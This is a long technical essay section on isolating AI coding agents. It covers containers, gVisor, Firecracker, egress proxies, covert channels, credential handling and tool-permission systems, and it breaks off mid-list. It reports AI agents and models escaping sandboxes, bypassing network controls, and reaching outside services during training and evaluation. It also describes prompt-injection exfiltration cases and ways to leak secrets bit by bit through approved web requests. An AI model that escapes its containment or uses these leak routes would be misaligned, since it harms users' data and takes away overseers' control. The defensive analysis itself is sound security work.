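The agent must not be able to write any file that an outside program trusts. Harness makers try to ensure this by adding settings files to the protected set $P$. NVIDIA argues that the agent should never be able to change these files, even with the user's approval.

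But $P$ is a denylist of files, so it can miss files that need protection. Claude Code protects the folders that hold its agent's skills and custom commands, while Cursor leaves its equivalent folders writable, so text planted in them could influence later sessions.

The list may also miss files that appear after the session starts. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox runtime builds its list only at launch, so it doesn't protect the settings of a repository that the agent creates later. On macOS, the runtime checks each write as it happens, so it covers new files too.

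Even a perfect list of settings files wouldn't satisfy the condition, because the project's own code also belongs to $X$. The developer wants the agent to edit that code and will eventually run it. Zed gives the example of an agent that adds a malicious script to a build file. The script runs when the developer next types `make` in an ordinary terminal.

The developer should therefore treat everything the agent has changed as untrusted. In the failing-test job, this means reading the changes before committing them and running the tests only inside the sandbox until then. Zed also suggests turning off editor features that automatically run code from the project. Cohen and colleagues would rather have vendors run such features under the same limits as the agent, so that safety doesn't depend on each developer remembering to turn them off.

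## Containers, virtual machines and the strength of the boundary

If a sandbox on the machine's own kernel doesn't provide enough separation, a developer can run the whole session, including the harness, in a container or virtual machine. How much this helps depends on which software must work correctly for the boundary to hold, and on what the developer connects to the container or virtual machine.

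### Containers

A container is a group of processes with its own folder tree, process list and network connections, and usually limits on memory and processor time. Docker, the best-known container tool, also packages a program with the libraries it needs, so the failing test can run with the right version of Python on any suitable machine.

*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains that Linux containers combine several kernel features, including the namespaces and seccomp filters that coding agents' sandboxes use. Code in a container still calls the host machine's kernel, so it can escape through a single exploitable flaw in any part of that kernel it can reach.

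An operator can shrink that part by blocking more system calls, but this stops some programs from working. A trivial program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 to run without problems. The trade-off is difficult for a coding agent because it may have to run almost any development tool.

### gVisor

gVisor, a container system from Google, puts another program between the tests and the host's kernel. This program, the Sentry, does much of the work of a Linux kernel itself. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, describe how it handles files. When a test opens and reads one, the steps are roughly these:

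1. The test makes its usual request, and the Sentry intercepts it.
2. If the file belongs to a file system that the Sentry keeps internally, the Sentry can generally answer without involving the host.
3. Otherwise it asks a helper process, the Gofer, which opens the file if the settings permit and passes it back.
4. The Sentry reads the file through the host's kernel and gives the contents to the test.

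In the version that Young and colleagues examined, the Sentry offered programs 211 of Linux's 319 system calls but needed only 55 itself. A seccomp filter limits it to those 55, which don't include the usual calls for opening a file or a network connection, because gVisor's engineers had identified those calls as common targets of attack.

Code that exploits a flaw in the Sentry therefore controls only a tightly restricted process. It needs a second flaw to escape, either in the Gofer or in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can reach. But a program that depends on one of the missing system calls may fail under gVisor, so a test could break for reasons unrelated to the bug.

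### Firecracker

A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel. A hypervisor uses processor features to confine the guest kernel to its own memory, and a companion program, the virtual machine monitor, imitates devices such as a disk and a network card. Firecracker is a small virtual machine monitor that Amazon wrote for Lambda, a cloud service that runs customers' programs for short periods. It works with KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and creates small virtual machines called microVMs.

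The tests can use every feature of the guest kernel, because the design doesn't rely on that kernel for security. If they exploit a flaw in the kernel, they control the virtual machine but are still inside it. To get out, they would have to exploit a flaw in the processor, KVM or Firecracker.

Agache and colleagues kept Firecracker small to reduce the number of such flaws. It has about 50,000 lines of code and imitates only a few devices, while QEMU, a widely used monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines and can imitate over 40 devices. Firecracker gives the guest a plain disk instead of a shared folder, because file-system code is large and complex and a shared folder would expose more of the host's kernel.

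An attacker who exploits a flaw in Firecracker may still be unable to take over the host, because a program called the jailer puts Firecracker itself in a sandbox before the guest starts. The sandbox has a filter that permits 24 system calls and 30 kinds of device request. The jailer offers less protection against a flaw in KVM, which is part of the host's kernel and adds about 120,000 lines to it.

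Code can also leak secrets without escaping. Programs that share a processor can sometimes infer each other's data from small differences in timing. Agache and colleagues list precautions against such side channels, including turning off a processor feature that lets two programs share a core. They also warn that Firecracker doesn't address leaks through power use or temperature. Side channels are a serious concern for a cloud company whose customers share hardware, but probably a minor one for a developer fixing a single test.

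### Start-up time, memory and speed

The Docker and gVisor figures below come from Young and colleagues, who tested gVisor in its more common mode. The Firecracker figures come from Agache and colleagues.

| | Docker's standard container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 1.01 seconds to create and remove | 1.12 seconds to create and remove | Under 0.125 seconds to reach the application's code |
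| Extra memory | No second kernel | 15 MB by design | About 3 MB, plus the guest kernel |
| Opening and closing a file | 2.4 microseconds | 28 microseconds inside the Sentry, 518 through the Gofer | Not measured |
| Small disk reads | Not measured | Not measured | About 13,000 a second, on a disk capable of 340,000 |
| Network | Close to normal speed | About a third of normal speed for a large download | About 15 gigabits a second, against 44 on the host |

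The start-up figures aren't directly comparable. Those for Docker and gVisor include the time to remove the container, while Firecracker's depends on a stripped-down guest kernel. Ubuntu's standard kernel took an extra 0.9 seconds to start in the same setup.

Even an eighth of a second is too slow for some of Lambda's requests, so Amazon keeps a few microVMs running in advance. If customers need $\lambda$ new machines per second and each takes $t$ seconds to start, the average number to keep ready is

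$$N = \lambda t$$

At 40 new machines per second, that is $40 \times 0.125 = 5$. A company running agents for many users could hide most of the start-up time the same way.

gVisor's slowdown depends heavily on what a program does. If a program normally spends a share $f$ of its time on requests that become $k$ times slower, its total running time grows by a factor of

$$1 + f(k - 1)$$

Opening a file through the Gofer took 216 times as long as in a standard container. A program that spends 1% of its time opening files would take about three times as long. This matters for the failing test because Python opens many files when it loads libraries. Young and colleagues found that loading popular Python libraries through the Gofer usually took two to four times as long as in a standard container. Keeping the libraries in the Sentry's own file system removed much of the delay.

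Some of these overheads have probably fallen since 2019. gVisor's *Performance Guide* separates overhead that comes from the implementation, such as a less efficient network component that is still improving, from overhead that comes from the extra layer itself. In an article about production use at the Chinese company Ant (gVisor, 2021), engineers wrote that they could reduce the overhead of intercepting system calls but not eliminate it. Most of Ant's applications made fewer than 200,000 system calls per second. Based on the figures from Young and colleagues, calls at that rate would slow an application by at most about 7% if the Sentry could answer every call itself.

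Agache and colleagues found that Firecracker added almost nothing to computation time. The disk limitations they reported date from 2020, and they expected to fix them.

A second of start-up time hardly matters for a single repair job, and speed is rarely a good reason to choose the weaker boundary. A virtual machine can also be more convenient than a sandbox that wraps individual commands. For example, Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's command sandbox, but Anthropic points to Docker Sandboxes, a product that gives the agent a microVM with its own copy of Docker.

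### What the configuration lets through

Let $G$ be everything outside the boundary that the developer has given the code access to, and let $E$ be everything it could reach by exploiting a flaw. The code can then affect

$$R = G \cup E$$

Replacing a container with a virtual machine makes $E$ smaller, or at least harder to reach. It does not shrink $G$, which a few common settings can expand to include almost the whole machine.

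One such setting is a shared folder. If a developer makes the entire home folder writable from inside a container, code running there can read or change any login keys or family photographs stored in it without escaping the container. Sharing only the project folder is much safer.

A less obvious risk is the control socket, a connection through which programs send commands to a background service, such as the one that starts and stops Docker's containers. That service normally has administrator rights on the host. If a developer exposes its socket inside a container, perhaps because the tests need to start a database, code in the container can use those rights.

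Docker can also start a container in a privileged mode that removes most of the restrictions. Developers sometimes turn this on to get a tool working, and the container looks the same as a restricted one.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports on SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, reliably escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes, and a later model saturated the benchmark. Every task contained a known weakness, so the results don't measure how well a patched, correctly configured container would hold. But given these results, it would be unwise to assume that an agent will overlook a configuration mistake.

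Anthropic suggests checking what an agent's container can write to, which credentials it can reach, and where it can connect. For the failing test, a developer could work through this list:

- Give the environment a copy of the project, with dummy passwords in secrets.env, and share no other folders.
- Run the agent as an ordinary user, without privileged mode.
- Keep the control sockets of Docker and similar services outside.
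- List every service the code can reach, including package stores and name lookup, and treat each one as part of the boundary.
- Permit only the network destinations the job needs.
- Set limits on memory, processor time and running time.
- Install security updates for the host's kernel and the container or virtual machine software.
- Delete the environment when the job is done, and read the changes before running them anywhere else.

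Deleting the environment matters because files left by one job can affect the next. Amazon reuses a microVM for repeated runs of one customer's function, but never for a different function, and replaces it after at most 12 hours.

A company may also have to stop people from bypassing the boundary. Anthropic publishes an example container for Claude Code with a firewall that blocks unapproved connections, but Claude Code doesn't require a container, so a developer can start it directly on the host unless the company's device management prevents this.

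### Containment at OpenAI

This problem is harder for laboratories, because they run models that haven't finished safety training. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation bypassed the controls that blocked their internet access and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR investigated the incident the following month.

OpenAI responded in part by reducing what its research code could reach. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and cut standing privileges. It also began changing its network so that an attacker who took over one job wouldn't automatically get wider access.

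OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's current safety measures. The Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞 covers them in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI publishes three-stage safety measures for AI in development: training cut off from the internet, halt within 35 seconds"). OpenAI's frontier models have no live internet access during training. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that they use a stored copy of the web instead.

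OpenAI places three boundaries around this work. A sandbox restricts what the model's code may do, a virtual machine separates that code from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts off the whole group of computers from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these boundaries to test them. Other software monitors all use of frontier models, and if it detects that a model has reached the internet, it stops the job and alerts security staff.

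A central system called the Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the Control Room fails, frontier research jobs also stop producing output. This is sensible because an agent could otherwise keep running by disabling the Control Room.

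An incident on September 20 showed the need for a faster way to stop agents. An agent in training used a configuration fault in a network service to reach an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the agent ran for two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

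The 35 seconds cover only the last part of such a delay. The total time an escaped agent can act is

$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{halt}}$$

Automatic stopping removes most of $t_{\text{decide}}$, and the Control Room limits $t_{\text{halt}}$. If detection took 15 minutes again, the agent would still have plenty of time to copy a file of passwords. A halt also can't recall anything the agent has already sent.

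### When the code inside is good at finding flaws

These boundaries are already used to contain potentially hostile code, although people sometimes object that they were designed for ordinary software. Lambda, which has run on Firecracker since 2018, executes arbitrary programs from hundreds of thousands of customers on shared machines. Its designers assume that any of this code may be hostile, and a skilled human attacker can rent space there for very little money.

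Even a highly capable model can't get code through a boundary that has no reachable flaw. A narrower interface is likely to have fewer flaws, and defenders can use capable models to find them before attackers do. Because Firecracker and gVisor are open source, a fix can protect everyone who installs it.

Nobody can be sure that a virtual machine has no remaining flaws, and models are getting better at finding them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its risk framework. Two months later, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* listed escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings of the company's own testing agents. Those agents were trying to escape and had a lot of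 computing power, so the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would do it. But it makes it hard to assume that a virtual machine will contain the best models just because it has withstood attacks by people.

Models can also keep trying. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities for unwanted actions. If each attempt at escape had an independent probability $p$ of success, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

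$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 1/10{,}000$, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, because they all fail if the boundary has no flaw, while a flaw found once may be exploitable everywhere until someone fixes it. Still, a boundary that is merely difficult to break offers less protection against something that can make many attempts in parallel with little effort.

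Extra layers help to the extent that they fail independently. A virtual machine inside an isolated network is better than either alone, but one mistake can defeat both if they depend on the same badly configured service. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers.

For a released model repairing a test, a patched microVM with little connected to it seems adequate. The agent usually has no reason to attack the boundary, and an outsider who hijacks it through a prompt injection would need a rare and valuable flaw to escape the microVM. The case for relying on a microVM is much weaker for the strongest models in training. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models, so it also monitors them. It adds that research can involve much larger groups of agents than ordinary use, such as the 10,000 it assembled to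 work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and that training involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

Isolation also has to loosen once a model starts doing real work. When OpenAI's staff begin using a new model, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, on classifiers and on monitoring.

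A developer can still decide what an escaped agent would find by choosing where it runs. An agent that escapes from a microVM on the developer's laptop could reach the login keys and photos stored there. If the agent instead runs in a rented virtual machine with only a copy of the project, it would escape onto the cloud company's server. This shifts some of the risk to the company and its other customers, but the company is much better equipped than the developer to watch for escapes.

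## Network access and secrets

A sandbox's network limits protect secrets.env only if its file limits hold too. With the network blocked, the tests can read the passwords but can't send them anywhere. But Anthropic warns that commands that can write anywhere could widen their own access by changing shell startup files, which later commands run. File limits alone aren't enough because the developer's login keys usually stay readable, and a command with network access could send them out.

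### How a request leaves the sandbox

Suppose the failing test needs a missing library, so the agent runs an installer that has to contact PyPI, Python's public package store. With Claude Code's sandbox on, the request goes roughly like this:

1. The sandbox gives the installer no direct route out, only a connection to the proxy.
2. Environment variables tell the installer where to find the proxy, which runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. The installer asks it for a connection to pypi.org.
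3. The proxy compares that name with its lists of allowed and denied sites. The allowlist starts empty, so the developer has to approve a new site, or the reviewing model does in auto mode.
4. If the name passes, the proxy looks up its numerical address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the one where a cloud server can fetch its own credentials.
5. The proxy opens the connection and passes data in both directions. If it refused at an earlier step, the installer gets an error instead.

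A program that ignores the environment variables in step 2 can't connect at all. This is why most database drivers and plain `ssh` fail in the sandbox, even when the site is on the allowlist. In OpenAI's Windows prototype, by contrast, such variables were the only barrier.

The lists contain domain names because the IP addresses behind them change, which makes rules based on IP addresses insufficient, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026). The proxy controls only the traffic that passes through it. Claude Code's built-in web fetch tool follows permission rules instead, so restricting which sites the sandbox can reach doesn't restrict that tool.

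*Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates coding agents in restricted environments, uses a proxy with a fixed list of 205 sites and a firewall rule that rejects any traffic from the agent's account that bypasses the proxy. Before each task, probes confirm that forbidden connections and attempted bypasses fail and that permitted connections work. If the sandbox doesn't pass, the software discards it and starts another. Developers could benefit from copying these checks, since a sandbox that failed to start is easy to mistake for a working one.

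### What the proxy can see

Most sites use TLS, which encrypts the traffic between a program and the site. The program has to give the proxy the site's name, and the proxy can measure how much data passes and when, but it can't read the contents or the rest of the web address. An upload of a small file such as secrets.env could therefore look much like an ordinary page request.

The proxy also has to rely on the site name the program gives it. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox can sometimes use a permitted name to reach a different site. The proxy in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) reduces this risk by rejecting a connection if the name in the TLS handshake doesn't match the one it approved.

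A proxy can see more if it decrypts the traffic, checks it, and encrypts it again before passing it on. Programs accept this only if the developer installs the proxy's certificate in the sandbox. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes such a proxy, whose rules can refer to a request's site, path, and method (whether it fetches or sends data). But the proxy then handles every password in transit, so a flaw in it could expose them all. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a sandbox that uses coarser rules so that traffic can stay encrypted, which "keeps the proxy out of the payload path".

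Filters can have bugs as well as blind spots. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported a flaw in the network filtering of Vercel Sandbox, a tool for running code in isolation. The flaw could let data out despite the list of approved sites.

Name lookups need the same care. To find a site's address, a program normally sends the name to a lookup service, and that message leaves the machine before the program connects to the site. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that this path often stays open even under the strictest egress rules. In the five steps above, the sandbox doesn't need to look up names itself. It sends the name to the proxy, which looks up only names on the allowlist.

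### Why a site is too coarse a unit

Suppose a developer allows access to github.com because the tests download data from it. An attacker can also host a repository there, under the same domain name. Docker warns that an agent could use such a broad domain to send data out.

This has already happened with other permitted sites. Willison describes how the security company PromptArmor got Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, which was possible because Anthropic's service was on the list. The default list in Google's Antigravity included a site built to record incoming requests. A domain on Salesforce's list had expired, so researchers registered it.

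An allowed site can also give an agent material it shouldn't have. *Avalon-M1* found that in some programming tasks, the public package store offered later versions of the repository the agent was supposed to fix, presumably with the fix already included.

Even with uploads blocked, an agent can leak a secret by requesting a page whose web address contains it, because the site's owner can read the address in the logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) also points out that many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so checking only the first address isn't enough.

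Permitting particular operations is safer than permitting whole sites. Claude Code's web version sends all git traffic through a proxy, which Anthropic says can check that the agent pushes only to the branch set for the session. *Who Grades the Agent?* applies the same idea to the connection with the model's provider. Its relay normally forwards requests to the model but not requests for the provider's file storage or web search, which would give the agent a way around the network restrictions. However, someone has to write such rules separately for each service, and researchers have given the problem little attention. In a July 2026 survey, Rashidi found only one paper on egress control for coding agents.

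### Lampson's confinement problem

Even if the developer approves each page, the agent's choice of page can carry information. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the general problem, in which a customer gives confidential data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. The program may stop working when it is confined, but it must be unable to leak the data.

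Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds. A program can write data to storage that the program's owner reads later. It can hide data in a legitimate channel, meaning output it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. It can also use a covert channel, which nobody intended for communication. For example, it can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can read the variations as a message. Leaking data through the choice of an approved page uses a legitimate channel, while leaking it through the timing of the request uses a covert one.

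A choice among $N$ pages conveys up to $\log_2 N$ bits. If the tests may request any of 1,024 pages, and an attacker can see which ones they request, each request conveys $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. The number of requests needed to send a 256-bit encryption key is therefore

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{256}{\log_2 1024} \right\rceil = \lceil 25.6 \rceil = 26$$

A proxy that checks these requests will find that all 26 are permitted. To detect whether they reveal the key, it would have to know which pages the program would have requested if the key had been different. Like Schneider's monitors, it can check only the run that took place.

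### Rate limits and fixed requests

If the proxy allows $r$ requests a minute, the page choices can leak at most $r \log_2 N$ bits a minute. At one request a minute, the key is gone in 26 minutes, so a rate limit gives it little protection. The limit helps much more with bulk data. The developer's employer might have 100 megabytes of source code, or $8 \times 10^8$ bits, which would take about 150 years to send this way. (Timing can carry extra bits, which these figures leave out.)

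Capping the total number of requests can protect a key. If each request reveals at most 10 bits, ten requests reveal at most 100 bits of a 256-bit key, and nobody can guess the other 156. But a random password of eight lowercase letters contains only $8 \log_2 26 \approx 37.6$ bits, so four requests are enough to reveal all of it.

Another approach is to fix the set of pages. ChatGPT automatically opens only web addresses that an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded. For any other address, it warns the user or tells the agent to try a different site. This stops an agent from writing a secret into a newly made address, but the agent can still choose among the recorded ones. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests also preventing repeat visits to the same address within a session. With 1,024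 pages this makes almost no difference, because 26 different pages in a chosen order still convey

$$\log_2 \frac{1024!}{998!} \approx 259.5 \text{ bits}$$

With 36 pages, however, a whole session could convey fewer than 140 bits.

Lampson proposed a stricter rule called masking, under which the customer determines everything the confined program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For the failing test, the developer could install a fixed list of libraries, then cut off the network before running any tests. The requests are then the same whatever secrets.env contains, so $N = 1$ and they convey $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. The developer has to choose the list before the agent reads any secrets, because otherwise the choice of libraries could leak them. *Avalon-M1* describes a similar sequence in which setup runs under one network policy and the environment switches to another before the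 agent's first command.

Covert channels are harder to close. Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson, as summarised in Purdue University lecture slides, considered giving each program a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity. It was unclear whether this could work, because users can also tell the time outside the system.

### Adding credentials outside the sandbox

A program can't leak a password through any of these channels if it never had the password. But programs often need credentials to do their work. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that an agent that holds a key can both use it and reveal it. A proxy can let the agent use the key without holding it, by adding the key to each request after the request leaves the sandbox.

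Suppose secrets.env contains a token for a web service that the test calls. On Linux, Claude Code can handle it as follows:

1. The test reads a copy of the file in which a placeholder replaces the token.
2. It sends the service a request containing the placeholder.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks that the service is on the list of sites that may receive this token.
4. It replaces the placeholder with the real token, encrypts the request again and sends it on.

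If the test sends the placeholder to a stranger, the stranger gets a useless string. If the developer forgets to turn on decryption, the service receives the placeholder and the login fails, but nothing leaks.

Other mistakes are more dangerous. If the developer doesn't say which sites may receive the token, the proxy will usually add it to requests to every allowed site. If the developer supplies a pattern to mark the secret part of the file and the pattern matches nothing, commands can read the real file by default. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file instead of substituting a placeholder, so a test that needs the token fails. The method doesn't help with database passwords, because most database drivers can't use the proxy.

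*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare. Its audit found credentials in shell startup files, `.env` files, and configuration files that any user could read. The design moves the credentials into a separate container, which adds them to requests and limits the number and size of those requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the container but can't copy the credentials.

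*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a commercial product built on the same principle. The agent's code completed authenticated calls without holding a reusable credential, and unrelated sites received no credentials. The test covered only one configuration, on the researchers' own account.

The agent can still use a key it cannot see. If the key permits deleting a production database, the agent can send the deletion request and the proxy will add the key.

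### Narrow tokens and test accounts

The credential should therefore permit as little as possible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that a static key works for anyone who has it, and that the service can't distinguish the intended agent from an attacker. An attacker who obtains a token can do less damage if it can only read one repository.

An expiry time also helps, mainly by limiting how long an attacker can use a stolen token. If a slow leak takes 26 minutes and the token expires after 15, the token will have expired before the attacker receives it, but most leaks are much faster than that.

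Many agents still get keys that grant broad access and never expire. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that agent software lacks standard practices for protecting credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping agents' keys in hardware, so that nobody can copy them, and having a person sign a statement of what each agent may do with its keys.

For a coding agent, a separate test account is often simpler. Willison recommends that any credentials an agent can see belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits. In the failing-test job, the developer could set up a test database with invented customers and its own password. If that password leaks, an attacker gains almost nothing. Unlike most measures against leaks, this also protects against mistakes. The agent that mistook a live database for a test copy could not have destroyed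 the live one if its password had opened only the copy.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is at risk of data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A prompt injection can then make the agent send the data out. Removing any one of the three stops this attack, even if the planted text misleads the model. Willison thinks external communication is generally the easiest to remove. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode that restricts outgoing requests to reduce this risk, though users lose some features.

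Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs to read untrusted input, access private data and communicate externally should not work without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's example is an assistant that reads email and sends replies. A malicious email could cause it to forward the whole inbox. Its developer can limit it to mail from trusted senders, give it no access to real private data, or have a person check each new message before it goes out.

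An agent's access may also change during a session. Meta suggests that an agent could start with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose outside communication when it opens internal systems. Labels that follow individual pieces of data can allow finer distinctions than a rule for the whole session.

In the failing-test job, third-party libraries and bug reports bring in untrusted text, secrets.env is private, and the agent has to edit files. If every edit counts as changing state, a useful coding agent always has property C. Trusting every library author isn't realistic either, so the practical choice is to remove B by giving the agent a copy of the project with dummy passwords.

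In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule's addition of state changes, because the trifecta covers only stolen data. But he soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without access to any private data. For example, it could put malicious code in the project, and the developer would later run it.

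Combining B and C can also cause serious harm. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can change production systems but reads only material from trusted authors. This protects it against injection, but it could still delete a live database by misinterpreting its task or going beyond it. Meta says the rule doesn't cover mistakes or excessive privileges, so an agent with only two of the three properties isn't necessarily safe.

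Low attack success rates in tests don't establish that such rules are unnecessary, although some developers think models now resist injection well enough to do without them. In a July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against its models in Claude Code's auto mode. If these were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.4%, but attackers don't choose at random, and they can keep changing an attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which Willison's review also covers, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted in this way. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the 12 had success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

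Willison also doubts that auto mode could stop a malicious package whose test instructions look ordinary but include installing a second package that steals data. An agent repairing a failing test has good reason to follow them. If its sandbox contains only dummy passwords and a copy of the project, the second package can't steal the real passwords.

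## Permissions attached to tools and data

Dummy passwords only help when the job doesn't need the real ones. An assistant that answers customers' emails has to read their records and send messages, and an agent that repairs a live database has to log in to it. A sandbox around the whole process does less for such jobs. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that an agent can read a private file through a permitted file request and send it out over a permitted connection without crossing the sandbox's boundary. To stop this, a harness has to limit individual tool calls or track where each piece of data came from.

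### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should have only the rights the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Ambient authority violates this principle by giving a test runner every right the developer has.

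*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) showed that a program's excess rights can also help a user who lacks them. A company's compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it recorded statistics. The same folder held the billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to write debugging output, and one gave the billing file's name. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

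The compiler was acting for both the company and the user, and a file name doesn't show whose permissions should apply. A coding agent is in much the same position. The developer's account lets the agent open secrets.env, and the file name can come from a stranger's bug report.

### Handing over a file instead of its name

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. Odersky and colleagues trace the idea to Dennis and Van Horn in 1966. An open file works this way on Unix-like systems. These two commands both count the lines in notes.txt:

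```
wc -l notes.txt
wc -l < notes.txt
```

In the first command, the shell passes `wc` a file name, and `wc` opens the file with the developer's rights, which would also let it open any of the developer's other files. In the second command, the shell opens the file and passes it to `wc` already open, so `wc` would still work if it had no right to open anything. On an ordinary desktop, `wc` keeps its ambient authority in both cases, so the second form is safer only if something else, such as a sandbox, takes that authority away.

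Requiring users to hand the compiler an open file for the debugging output would have prevented Hardy's accident. The user could not have handed over the billing file, because they had no right to open it for writing.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that an owner can take back a capability by giving the program a reference to a small forwarding object and later switching the forwarder off. They are answering the objection that capabilities are hard to take back once a program has them.

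Language models add a difficulty that Hardy's compiler didn't have. Ordinary code can keep track of which reference came with which request, but a model reads the developer's request and the stranger's bug report in the same prompt. If the agent has legitimate access to both the passwords and a way to send email, an injection may still cause it to put the passwords in an email.

### One broad tool undoes the rest

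Restricting individual tools achieves little if another tool can run arbitrary code under the developer's account. A file tool may be blocked from opening `secrets.env`, but the agent can write a short program that opens it. Allowlist entries such as `python *` or `pytest` create the same problem. A permission system that checks only tool calls therefore needs a sandbox around any tool that executes code.

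### Rules on tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a component that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. A rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is "alice". A call $c$ goes through if

$$\text{no forbid rule matches } c \;\wedge\; \text{some allow rule matches } c$$

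This is an allowlist, but no shell rewrites a tool call after the check.

A fixed list broad enough for every task would allow too much during any one of them. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy for each request and propose changes as the agent learns more. An injection could mislead this model too, so ordinary software checks its proposals. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only if

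$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

To check this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that $P'$ allows and $P$ doesn't. If there is one, the change needs approval.

In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account. The policy model therefore requests access to tools that read email and post messages, and Progent seeks approval. Once the agent has looked up the account name, Progent narrows the Slack rule to that recipient without seeking approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call and instructs the agent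 to continue with the original task.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and Slack, with hostile instructions planted in the tools' output. GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the policies. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

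The test automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person with good security judgement reviewed the policies instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so careful review may be realistic for tasks like these.

Progent's rules don't depend on where an argument's contents came from. The Slack rule in the example fixes the recipient but allows any message text, so an agent that has read a password can put it in a permitted message.

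### Permissions that expire

Even a permission that the agent needs at one point can become a risk if it lasts for the rest of the session. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, calls this leftover access lingering authority and presents a system, PORTICO, that removes it. Before the agent starts, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request, and when each grant ends. In one task the agent has to pass a timeout setting from one source file, `api.py`, to another, `serialization.py`:

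1. At the start, the agent can edit `api.py`, read and edit its test file, and run that test.
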